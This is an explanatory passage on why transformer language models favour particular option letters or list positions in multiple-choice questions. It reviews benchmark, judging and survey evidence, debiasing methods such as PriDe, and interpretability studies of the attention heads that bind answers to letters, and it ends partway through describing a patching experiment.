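# Internal mechanisms behind option-position and label biases in transformer language models

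## Option biases and the parts of a transformer that can cause them

A large language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. To ask a model a multiple-choice question, researchers usually print the question, list the options behind the letters A to D, end the prompt with "Answer:" and take the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. They use this format to test knowledge, to have one model judge another's writing, and to survey models about politics or values. These uses assume that the model's choice reflects the content of the option, but the choice often also depends on the option's label or its position in the list. Selection bias is the general term for any systematic tendency to pick options for reasons other than their content.

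Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The options were (A) flashlights and extra batteries, (B) hats and sunscreen, (C) raincoats and umbrellas, and (D) insect spray and jackets. A copy of the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits correctly answered "A". They then moved the flashlights to the end of the list, which made hats and sunscreen option A. The copy still answered "A", and did so in the other two rotations as well. The unrounded model chose the flashlights in all four positions.

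The researchers found this question using a rule that searches for such cases, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is. Across 1,200 questions, though, the rounded copy chose A 78% of the time and the unrounded model chose D 40% of the time, compared with 25% per option for an even spread. The questions and their orders were the same for both, and only the weights differed.

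### Labels, places and symbol sets

Label bias is a preference for a particular option symbol, wherever it appears in the list. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls it token bias. Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, whatever symbol marks it. The usual layout puts A first and D last, and a single ordering cannot separate the two biases. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions from research literature chose D for 22 of its 50 answers, which could reflect a preference for either the letter or the last place. Changing the symbols while keeping the places fixed helps separate them. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of four options on legal questions about 9% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits,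 which is a position bias against the first option.

Symbol-set sensitivity is a change in accuracy when an experimenter replaces the whole set of symbols. Zheng and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, fell slightly, from 67.2% with A/B/C/D to 65.8% with 1/2/3/4. A model can lose accuracy this way without favouring any one symbol. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) points out that a model can also change its answers when the options are reordered without favouring any position overall, if the changes cancel out over many questions. A choice is content-driven only if the model picks the same option text when the order and symbols change.

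Exam questions have known right answers, so researchers can measure how option bias affects accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues moved every right answer in MMLU to A, llama-30B's score rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and when they moved them all to D, it fell to 41.2%.

### How far the problem persists

The problem persists in newer models. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three models compare pairs of summaries, each pair in both orders. Each model could answer A, B, or C for a tie. The counts below cover the comparisons in which the verdict depended on the order, excluding ties.

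| Judge | Order-dependent verdicts | First both times | Second both times | Neither pattern | Estimated bias β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 |

The last column comes from a simple model of the judge. Let θ be how much better summary A is than summary B, and β how strongly the judge favors the summary shown first. The log-odds that the judge prefers A are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second, so separating quality from position requires testing both orders. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimate of β implies odds of roughly 110 to 1 in favor of the second of two equally good summaries. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the uncertainty band for β includes zero.

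Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a preference for the "second position", but a preference for the letter B would produce the same table. Their prompt always labels the first summary "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B", and the judge answers with the letter.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias shrinks as models grow and when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Capable models can still show it, however. In *Tampered ML* (2026), where models had to tell an original research design from a version with a planted flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible position effects. It had recognised the flaw in 92.0% of the cases where it chose correctly in only one of the two orders. Option order can evidently change a model's choice even when the model has recognised the relevant content.

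Benchmarks can also hide position bias when a model's accuracy is very high. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested four commercial models on questions from five MMLU subjects, using every possible order of the options, for a total of 24,000 calls. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's base accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Tamba argues that above that range, the bias should be considered unmeasurable rather than absent.

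High accuracy limits how much a model's answers can favour one position. If the correct answer appears in each of four positions equally often, only errors can make the model choose one position more than the others. A model with 98% accuracy that chooses D whenever it is wrong will choose D only 27% of the time. At 70% accuracy, the same bias would raise that share to 55%.

The lower edge of the band seems less general. Khan and colleagues' rounded copy of Qwen3-0.6B scored 35%, far below the band, yet had a very strong bias towards A. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tests models on multiple-choice questions about videos, likewise reports a clear bias towards early options only in its weakest model, Phi-3.5-Vision. Weak models may have looked different in Tamba's tests because those covered only four vendors and one benchmark.

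### When the letter is read as an opinion

Opinion questions have no right answers, so there is no maximum score and no answer key to reveal a bias. Option bias can strongly affect results on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a model that always picks the first option, "Strongly Disagree", scores about 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. This markedly authoritarian position comes entirely from the order of the answers.

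Measured effects are smaller than this limiting case but still large. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale moved the average survey answer by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale in models built on the small Phi-3-mini. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports systematic order effects in all its models on four-option questions from OpinionQA, a set of public-opinion survey items. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between texts written by humans and by other models, and the order of the texts determined the choice on 8% to 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%.

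*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the value systems of language models, hypothesizes that option bias may express indifference. It gives examples in which GPT-4o picks "A" in both orders of a forced choice, which a model without a preference might do because it has to output something. Averaging over both orders counts such pairs as a 50–50 split, and the averaged data fit a consistent ranking of outcomes much better than the raw data do.

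The better fit is evidence, but a 50–50 split has more than one possible cause. A model that ignores the options also produces one, as *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) notes about AI shopping agents, which chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The need to output something also doesn't explain Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts in *BayesJudge*. The judge could declare a tie, but it still chose the second summary both times in 794 comparisons.

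*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on this dispute from models choosing between gambles. The gambles were designed to vary the content signal, which is the strength of preference in log-odds after removing the effect of position. The signal averaged 6.1 when one gamble was better in both return and risk, 4.2 when a higher return came with more risk, and 1.8 when the two gambles had equal estimated utility. Position had no effect on behaviour when one gamble was strongly preferred, and its influence grew steadily as the preference weakened. This pattern fits a push towards one slot that is always present but determines the choice only when the content signal is weak. Such a push would have the most effect at indifference, but it could also override a mild preference.

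### From the prompt to a letter

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, is built in a way that makes a constant push easy to picture, because its parts work by addition. The network first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the letter in front of an option is typically a token of its own. Each token receives a vector, a long list of numbers, which the network then updates layer by layer. Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, a study of GPT-2, write the update for token *i* at layer ℓ as

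$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The running vector *x* is the residual stream. The attention heads add *a* to it, and the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, adds *m*. Components only add to the stream, but a later one can cancel an earlier one's contribution by adding an opposing vector.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. Each has two halves. The query-key part compares the current token with the earlier ones and gives each a weight, which settles where the head takes information from. The value-output part settles what the head copies from there and in what form it arrives:

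$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{h}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

*h* indexes the heads, *A* contains the attention weights from the query-key part, and the two *W* matrices form the value-output part. The condition *j* ≤ *i* is the causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later ones. The mask and the positional encoding, which supplies word order, already make the model process early and late options differently.

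The feed-forward layer works on one token at a time. It holds thousands of value vectors, fixed after training, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

$$m_i^{\ell} = \sum_n k_i^{\ell,n}\, v^{\ell,n}$$

Only the coefficients *k* depend on the prompt. If a value vector *v* points towards the letter A, it raises the score of A whenever its coefficient is positive, whatever answer A labels.

At the last token of the prompt, the network rescales the final residual stream and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a raw score, or logit, for each token, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D has the largest logit. A preference for a letter or position can enter through what the attention heads attend to, what they copy, the value vectors,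 or the output matrix.

Finding out which of these causes a bias requires access to the model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of the Claude and GPT judges above private. Most of the evidence on mechanisms comes from small open models answering questions that have a correct answer. Li and Gao's GPT-2 models, for example, have between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

### Reading a component and changing it

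A toy model with invented numbers shows what the main methods can establish. It has one attention head followed by one feed-forward layer, and it answers the power-failure question with two options, flashlights and hats. It answers "A" when the logit of A minus the logit of B is above zero. The head responds to content, adding +1.5 to this difference when flashlights are option A and −1.5 when they are option B. The feed-forward layer adds +2.0 in either order. The total is +3.5 with flashlights first and +0.5 with hats first, so the model answers "A" both times. The table shows what happens in the hats-first run when a researcher changes one component.

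| Change in the hats-first run | A minus B | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | A |
| Head output copied from the flashlights-first run | +3.5 | A |
| Feed-forward output copied from the flashlights-first run | +0.5 | A |
| Head output set to zero | +2.0 | A |
| Feed-forward output set to zero | −1.5 | B |
| Feed-forward output set to its average over both orders | +0.5 | A |

The logit lens converts an intermediate vector into token scores by applying the output matrix to it, without changing the run. The vector can be, for example, the output of one head, one weighted value vector or the residual stream at a middle layer. In the toy example, it would give +2.0 towards A for the feed-forward layer in both option orders, which makes that layer a likely source of the bias.

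The lens reading does not prove that the layer causes the answer. Suppose a later head adds −2.0 whenever it detects the layer's push. The layer's lens reading stays the same, but removing the layer leaves the answer unchanged, because the correction disappears along with the push. The lens can also miss a real cause. An early head might mark the right option for a later head to use, with output that doesn't resemble any letter.

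Activation patching does intervene, by overwriting activations in one run with stored activations from a run on a different input and then observing the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The basic experiment takes three passes: one on a source prompt, one on a slightly different target prompt, and one on the target prompt with a single activation swapped in from the source (*PatchLens*, 2026). In the toy example, swapping the head's output moves the score from +0.5 to +3.5, so the head carries information about where the flashlights are.

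Swapping the feed-forward output between the two runs has no effect, even though that layer is the sole cause of the wrong answer, because its output is the same in both. Patching can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. A researcher who compares only reordered versions of a question will therefore find the parts that track content or order, but may miss one that always favours A.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. In the toy, doing this to the feed-forward layer identifies it as the source of the bias, because the answer then follows content, becoming "B" with the hats first and staying "A" with the flashlights first. However, a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, so a change in the answer can reflect general disruption. Mean ablation avoids much of this problem by substituting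 the component's average output over a set of prompts. But if the component pushes towards a letter equally on every prompt, the average contains the same push, and the answer does not change, as the last row of the table shows. When a bias hardly varies from question to question, a null result under mean ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component does not cause it, unless the average comes from prompts on which the component does not favour the letter.

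None of these interventions shows which route a component acts through. The feed-forward layer and the output matrix both read the head's output from the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) presents path patching as an extension of activation patching to the connections between components. Path patching replaces the head's output for only one recipient. Replacing it for the feed-forward layer alone leaves the toy model's score at +0.5, while replacing it for the output matrix alone gives +3.5, so the head acts on the letter directly. In a real transformer, the contributions do not simply add up, because the network rescales the residual stream between layers and a change in one component alters what all later ones compute.

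## Telling a preference for a letter from a preference for a place

Because A normally labels the first option, a model that favours the letter A gives the same answers as one that favours the first position. Zheng and colleagues raised this problem about GPT-4, which earlier researchers had found to favour the response from "Assistant 1".

Moving the correct answer among the options doesn't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a place, because each letter stays in the same place. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the correct answers to questions about teaching at A, B, C and D in turn and found that some models avoid D. It acknowledges that this test cannot show whether they avoid the letter or the last place. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* moves the correct answer in the same way, typically through options labelled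 (A) to (D), so what it calls position bias may include label bias.

One way to write the problem down is to give each option a score with three parts:

$$s = c(\text{text}) + \lambda(\text{letter}) + \pi(\text{place})$$

Here *c* is the effect of the content, λ the label bias and π the position bias. These effects may not simply add in real models. But even when they do, λ(A) and π(first) always occur together as long as A stays first, so reordering the option texts can reveal only their combined effect.

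The two biases need different mechanisms. A constant preference for A needs no information about the list, so a feed-forward value vector pointing towards A could supply it at the last token of the prompt. A preference for the first place, whatever letter stands there, needs attention heads to bring that letter to the last token. A component that raises the score of A in prompts that list A first could contribute to either bias. Listing B first and A second would help to tell which, because a component that favours the letter would still raise the score of A, while one that favours the first place would raise the score of B.

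A remedy can work even if we don't know whether a model prefers a letter or a place. *PageRecall* describes a system that chose D too often. The system answered each question with the texts in three different arrangements, and a majority vote decided the final answer. Accuracy on the development questions rose from 0.854 to 0.902, though only two answers changed. Voting counteracts both a preference for D and a preference for the last place, so the improvement doesn't show which one the system had.

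### Moving letters and places separately

In an option list, each text has a letter and a place, and each letter has a place. An experimenter cannot change only one of these three pairings, because any two of them determine the third. Telling a preference for a letter from a preference for a place requires changing which letter is in which place, but ordinary reordering moves the texts and leaves the letters where they are.

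Zheng and colleagues separated the letter from the position by shuffling the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. They were the first to argue that most selection bias comes from the letter, using 20 models and three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions), and CommonsenseQA (five options per question). They measured the bias with RStd, the standard deviation of recall across the letters, in percentage points. Recall for A is the share of questions with the right answer at A that the model answers correctly. RStd is zero when the model finds the right answer equally often under every letter.

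| gpt-3.5-turbo | MMLU RStd | MMLU accuracy | ARC RStd | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in normal order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling the letters hardly changed RStd, as expected if the bias was toward labels. Each letter now appeared in every place, so a preference for places would have averaged out. Removing the letters almost eliminated the imbalance. Zheng and colleagues concluded that selection bias comes mainly from label bias, and that position bias is weaker and varies irregularly between models and tasks.

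The paper acknowledges that a list that runs B, D, A, C is unnatural, and accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points with the shuffled prompt. A model that makes more errors can also choose more unevenly, so some of the imbalance that remained after shuffling may come from the harder prompt.

Commercial models gave nearly the opposite result. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked each question twice and counted how often the answer changed. In one test they reversed the letters but left the texts in place. In another they reversed the order of the options, and each text kept its letter. Across PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 on six benchmarks, reversing the order changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 31.0% of its answers when the order changed and 24.2% when the letters changed.

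The two groups used different releases of GPT-3.5 and different measures. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, whereas RStd reflects only changes that favour some letters over others. Both results could therefore be right even for the same model.

Results for the Llama 2 chat models in the same study show how much the ordinary test can miss. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed on Winogrande, a commonsense benchmark with two options per question. The first two rows describe hypothetical models that ignore content.

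| Model | Letters reversed, texts in place | Order reversed, texts keep letters | Texts swapped, A still first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same place | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always picks the same letter | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |

The three real models look alike on the ordinary test, shown in the last column. They differ in the other columns, where the 7B model behaves almost exactly like one that always picks the same place, and the 13B model like one that always picks the same letter. All three scored below 50% on Winogrande, so content had little influence on their choices. The contrast was much weaker on the other benchmarks, and Wei and colleagues found no consistent tendency across the Llama models.

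More recent tests suggest that models respond to an option's place rather than its label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first legal option under Latin letters, Cyrillic letters and digits alike. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from lists of up to 160 numbered candidates favoured those near the start. They still did so when the numbering was reversed, so the preference did not depend on low numbers.

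*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) measures the two biases separately in models already trained with reinforcement learning to answer consistently when options are reordered. On JudgeBench, where a model judges competing responses, verdicts were 79.0% consistent when only the labels changed and 45.5% consistent when only the order changed. Labels mattered little on ARC-Challenge, where consistency under label changes was 95.6%.

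On PreferenceBench, another judging benchmark, the trained models were 87.2% consistent when labels and places moved together, but 62.8% consistent when only the labels moved and 66.9% when only the order changed. The models had been trained on the combined changes, so they may have learned to offset one bias against the other in that familiar layout without removing either.

The answer may also differ between models. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced the labels A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order, then shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. Models still favoured particular symbols, and shuffling changed the bias unpredictably.

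*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless adopts the attribution to letters for a benchmark of cultural values, in which neither of the two options is correct. It also cites a finding that 43 models favoured "A" even with the options in random order. If the first option was always labelled A, a preference for the first place would explain that finding equally well. The evidence from Zheng and colleagues comes from questions with right answers, so it can't establish why a model's answers about values depend on order.

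### Removing the letters or making them all the same

Across the 20 models, removing the letters reduced RStd by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA. RStd fell from 17.4 to 2.6 for llama-13B on MMLU, but for llama-2-13B it rose from 7.5 to 9.6 on MMLU and from 6.0 to 11.5 on ARC. Zheng and colleagues suggest that in models where it rose, label bias and position bias had been counteracting each other.

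Removing the letters also changes how a model must answer. For the open models, the researchers computed the length-corrected probability of each option's full text and took the highest. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo to write out its chosen option. Average accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. The drop in bias might therefore come partly from the new way of answering.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested these two changes separately and together in *ABCD*. Their protocol puts the same dash in front of every option, so the options still have places but the model has no symbol to prefer. The model reasons, then writes out the text of its answer, and a small embedding model, which converts sentences into vectors, matches that text to the most similar option. They ran 13 open models on five established benchmarks and moved the right answer through every place. On average, the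 variance in accuracy between placements was 0.33 times the variance with letters.

Part of that reduction comes from models copying the letter in the prompt's solved examples, which has little to do with a built-in preference for letters. On four of the five benchmarks, the researchers moved the right answers in the examples along with those in the test questions, so a model could score well by repeating the examples' letter. To measure this, they built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words, each with an arbitrary "right" answer. Chance is 25%, but some models scored above 95% in the standard format. With dashes and full-text answers, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25%.

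GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, offers a cleaner comparison because the examples stayed the same throughout. Its average variance ratio was 0.49, and variance fell in nine of the 13 models. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the average ratio was 0.99, so the protocol brought no overall gain.

Nowak and colleagues tested the two changes separately on NonsenseQA, and requiring full-text answers reduced the inflated scores more than replacing the letters with dashes did. This supports the suspicion that removing letters reduces bias partly by changing the answer format. It also fits the idea that label bias arises more when the model outputs a letter than when it reads one in the list. However, NonsenseQA mainly measures copying from examples, and the main tests by Zheng and colleagues used no examples.

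Removing letters can strengthen a preference for place. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where each model put the correct answer. With labels, the Llama models often put it at A, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and the Gemini models favoured B and C. Without labels, nine of the ten models put it first more often. DeepSeek-Reasoner did so 55.2% of the time, up from 28.5% with labels, and across all ten models the odds of it coming first rose by 76%. The exception was Gemini-2.5-Flash, which put the correct answer third 48.5% of the time without labels.

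A model writing a question has to produce a correct answer and three wrong ones, whereas a model answering a question chooses from a finished list. The writing model may put the correct answer first simply because the wrong ones are variations on it. So although the study shows that labels can reduce a preference for place, it doesn't show that a model would pick the first option more often when answering questions without letters.

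Tang and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the residual stream in the question text. Before the model had written any options, these classifiers predicted better than chance where it would put the correct answer. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they then tried to move correct answers from A to B by adding a vector to the residual stream near the end of the question. The vector was the average residual stream for questions whose answer ended up at B, minus the average for those at A. At layer 13, this moved 22.2% of 200 answers from A to B, compared with roughly 8–10% for random vectors of the same length.

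The intervention sometimes changed the question as well. For example, a question about the world's largest desert became one about the largest continent. In these questions, A was the first option and B the second, so the added vector too could represent either the letters or their positions.

### Options with identical text

All of these methods leave differences in content between the options. An experimenter can remove those differences by giving every letter the same text, so that no option is better than another. If a model's choices are then uneven over many such questions, the cause must be the letters, the places or both. The test works for choices between actions or gambles as well as for exam questions.

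Identical texts alone cannot separate letter from place, so the experimenter also has to vary the order of the letters. Suppose a model sees two identical options and answers A 80% of the time when A comes first, and 60% of the time when B comes first. In log-odds, these are 1.39 and 0.41. Let λ be the advantage of A over B, and π the advantage of the first place over the second:

$$\lambda + \pi = 1.39, \qquad \lambda - \pi = 0.41$$

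This gives λ = 0.90 and π = 0.49, so the invented model is biased towards both the letter A and the first place, and its letter bias is almost twice as strong. π would be zero if the model had answered A 80% of the time in both layouts, and λ would be zero if its share of A answers had fallen to 20% when B came first.

Identical options are unusual in a prompt, so a model tested with them might react to the repetition itself, for example by choosing A as a convention. The test also measures bias only when the content of the options gives no reason to choose between them, so a strong result doesn't necessarily mean that the bias changes many answers to ordinary questions.

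Hiding the question and showing only the options is a weaker substitute because the options still carry content. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of legal exam items when it saw only the options. But GPT-5.6 picked the correct option 51.5% of the time without seeing the question, even though the researcher had already removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could reliably guess.

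The researcher put the correct answer in each of the four slots in turn to separate the effect of content from the model's preference for a letter or place. A model that ignores content averages 25% accuracy over the four placements, however strong its preference, so accuracy above 25% reflects content. This method cannot separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a place, because each slot keeps the same letter.

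### Estimating the bias as a prior

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a way to correct the bias without deciding where it comes from. Their method, PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", treats the model's answer as the product of two preferences:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{text behind it})$$

The prior is the probability the model would assign to each letter if the options' contents were equally preferred. For example, two texts, X and Y, might have content preferences of 0.45 and 0.55, with a prior of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

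| Order | Product for A | Product for B | Observed A | Observed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is A, Y is B | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 | 0.551 | 0.449 |
| Y is A, X is B | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 | 0.647 | 0.353 |

The model answers "A" both times, although its content preference is for Y. PriDe recovers the prior by taking the geometric mean of each letter's observed probability over the two orders, which is 0.597 for A and 0.398 for B. These become 0.6 and 0.4 when scaled to add up to one. The content terms cancel because each letter appears once with each text. Dividing the observed probabilities in the first row by the prior and rescaling gives 0.45 for X and 0.55 for Y, so the corrected answer is Y.

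With four options, the method rotates the option texts through the letters on a small sample of questions, averages the estimated priors, and applies the average to the rest. When the sample is 5% of MMLU, this uses 1.15 times as much computation as asking each question once, compared with four times as much for rotating every question. The method lowered llama-30B's RStd from 8.5 to 3.6 and raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 54.0%. The gain in accuracy was small because 31.4% of the changed answers went from wrong to right, while 25.2% went from right to wrong. llama-2-70B started with a lower RStd of 4.1, and the correction raised it to 5.7.

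PriDe assumes that the content preference stays the same however the options are ordered, and that the prior does not depend on which text is paired with which letter. If a model's preference for a particular text changes when that text appears early, PriDe can no longer separate the two factors.

Even when the assumptions hold, the prior combines any preference for a letter with any preference for its place. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their prior includes position bias because each letter always appears in the same place. In the example, the prior favours A by 1.5 to 1. That could come entirely from a preference for the letter A, entirely from a preference for the first place, or from a 3-to-1 preference for the letter A partly offset by a 2-to-1 preference for the second place.

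PriDe applies the same correction in all three cases, but editing the model's weights would have different effects. In the last case, removing the component that favours A would leave a model that prefers the second option by 2 to 1. Even a successful edit would therefore reverse the bias and make it stronger. Opposing preferences like these would explain why llama-2-13B became more biased without the letters.

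## How attention heads find and output the chosen letter

Knowing what a component does when the model answers well helps to show whether that component is biased. To answer with a letter, a model has to evaluate the options, select one, link that option's text to its letter, and raise the letter's logit. The linking step, known as symbol binding, is a separate skill, and a model that lacks it can select the right option and still output the wrong letter.

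*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared three sizes of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU, about chance, when it had to give the letter, and 32% when the researchers scored the texts of the options instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. Only this version beat chance on a synthetic task that needs no knowledge, where the question names a word and the model gives the letter of the option that repeats it. The smaller versions spread their probability evenly over A to D, so they had learned the answer format but not which letter goes with which option.

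### Letter heads in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues then looked for the parts of the 70B model, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads each, that directly affect the letter. They used the logit lens to measure each component's direct effect on the four letters and subtracted the average, so a component counted only if it raised the right letter more than the others. They averaged the results over 128 prompts from six MMLU subjects in which the model does well.

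Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying the outputs of all 45 from a run with a different right answer recovered most of the model's accuracy at giving that answer. The researchers sorted the 32 heads by what they attend to from the last token of the prompt.

| Type of head | Number | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | 6 | The label of the right answer |
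| Single letter | 9 | One fixed label |
| Uniform | 3 | All labels about equally |
| Amplification | 11 | The last few tokens of the prompt |
| Other | 3 | Mixed |

It is unclear how the correct letter heads find the right label, because each label comes before its option's text and the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. The token "C" can therefore contain information about whether A or B was right, but not about C's own text. Lieberum and colleagues think that the heads probably look up the label of an answer the model has already chosen. But a head could also determine the answer from the labels alone, by ignoring every label after the right one and choosing the last of those that remain. They consider it plausible that one head in layer 30 does something like this.

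Using path patching, the researchers found a group of earlier heads that they call content gatherers. These heads attend from the last token of the prompt to the final tokens of the correct option's text. They write information from those tokens into the residual stream at the last token, where the correct letter heads use it to form their query. The clearest example, head 18 in layer 24, has a small direct effect on the letters but a very large total effect. The gatherers sometimes split their attention between two options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer.

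So the model seems to find the option by its text first and look up the label afterwards. To see how the lookup works, Lieberum and colleagues split each query *q* and each key *k* (the vectors that a head compares to set its attention) into an average over many prompts, marked μ, and a deviation from that average, marked δ. The attention score is then a sum of four terms:

$$q \cdot k = q_\mu \cdot k_\mu + q_\delta \cdot k_\mu + q_\mu \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$$

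The first two terms are the same for every label, and only the last distinguished the right label from the others. Three dimensions were enough to reproduce the heads' behaviour on ordinary questions. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the corner for the right answer, though less cleanly.

A fixed preference for one label could enter through the third term, because the average query doesn't depend on the question. An example with invented numbers shows when this would matter. Suppose the right answer is C, and the last term gives C a score of 3 and each other label −1. The third term raises A's score by 1 relative to the other labels. The table shows how attention changes as the deviations of both queries and keys get shorter.

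| Length of the deviations | Attention to C | Attention to A | Attention to B and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 92% | 5% | 2% |
| Half | 43% | 26% | 16% |
| A quarter | 28% | 28% | 22% |

The content signal is the product of two deviations, so it falls to a sixteenth when both shrink to a quarter of their size. The preference for A depends on only one of them, so it falls only to a quarter. A head's preference that is too weak to change the answer on familiar prompts can therefore decide it on unfamiliar ones.

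Lieberum and colleagues had guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in an enumeration", which should work for any set of symbols. When they changed the labels to random capitals such as O, E, B and P, queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but the deviations were smaller. The three-dimensional version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly, and the correct letter heads paid almost no attention to the digits and seemed to contribute nothing. The feature is thus partly about order in a list and partly about the particular letters A to D. It doesn't seem to depend on the exact token position, since patching worked between prompts of different lengths.

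*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, identifies four attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that consistently single out one option symbol, whichever set of symbols is used. How strongly they single it out varies from set to set.

Even in a model that answers well, some components favour particular letters. The nine single letter heads each attend mostly to one label, whichever answer is right. If a head pushed towards B with constant strength, its effect would average to zero over equally many questions with each right answer. So either these heads' effects vary somewhat with the answer, or the sample was uneven. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the heads might together form a working procedure, although most of them couldn't do so alone. Most of the 13 feed-forward layers likewise helped with one or two letters and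 had little effect, or even a harmful one, on the others. A good score may therefore depend on many components whose letter biases happen to offset each other.

The Chinchilla results also don't fit neatly with the account of gatherers and letter heads. When the right answer was B, patching almost any one of the 45 components by itself lowered B's score, and the researchers could not explain why. Later components may compensate for a patch, which would distort measurements of this kind.

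### The place first and the symbol later

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024) studied the same process in smaller models with public weights, namely Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 0724 7B. They used MMLU, HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) and a copying task they created called Colors. A Colors prompt might state that corn is yellow, ask what colour corn is, and offer yellow, grey, blue and pink. Every model they tested always gave the right colour when it could answer with the word, so if a model fails at Colors when it has to answer with a letter, it fails because of the format.

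The researchers put the right answer in each of the four positions and labelled the options A/B/C/D, 1/2/3/4 or Q/Z/R/X, which makes twelve prompts per question. They kept the best model of each family for the internal analysis. Many of the models were almost perfect on Colors and much worse on the other two benchmarks, so their errors on those two came from the difficulty of the questions, not from binding.

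Their patching experiment uses two versions of a question that the model answers correctly, for example, with "yellow" at A in one and at B in the other. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the B version into the A version, one layer at a time, and recorded the scores of all four letters after each replacement.

If the replacement happens before the choice reaches the last token, later heads can still read the options of the A version, so the model answers "A" as usual. Once the choice is in the stream, the replacement swaps in the other choice and the model answers "B".

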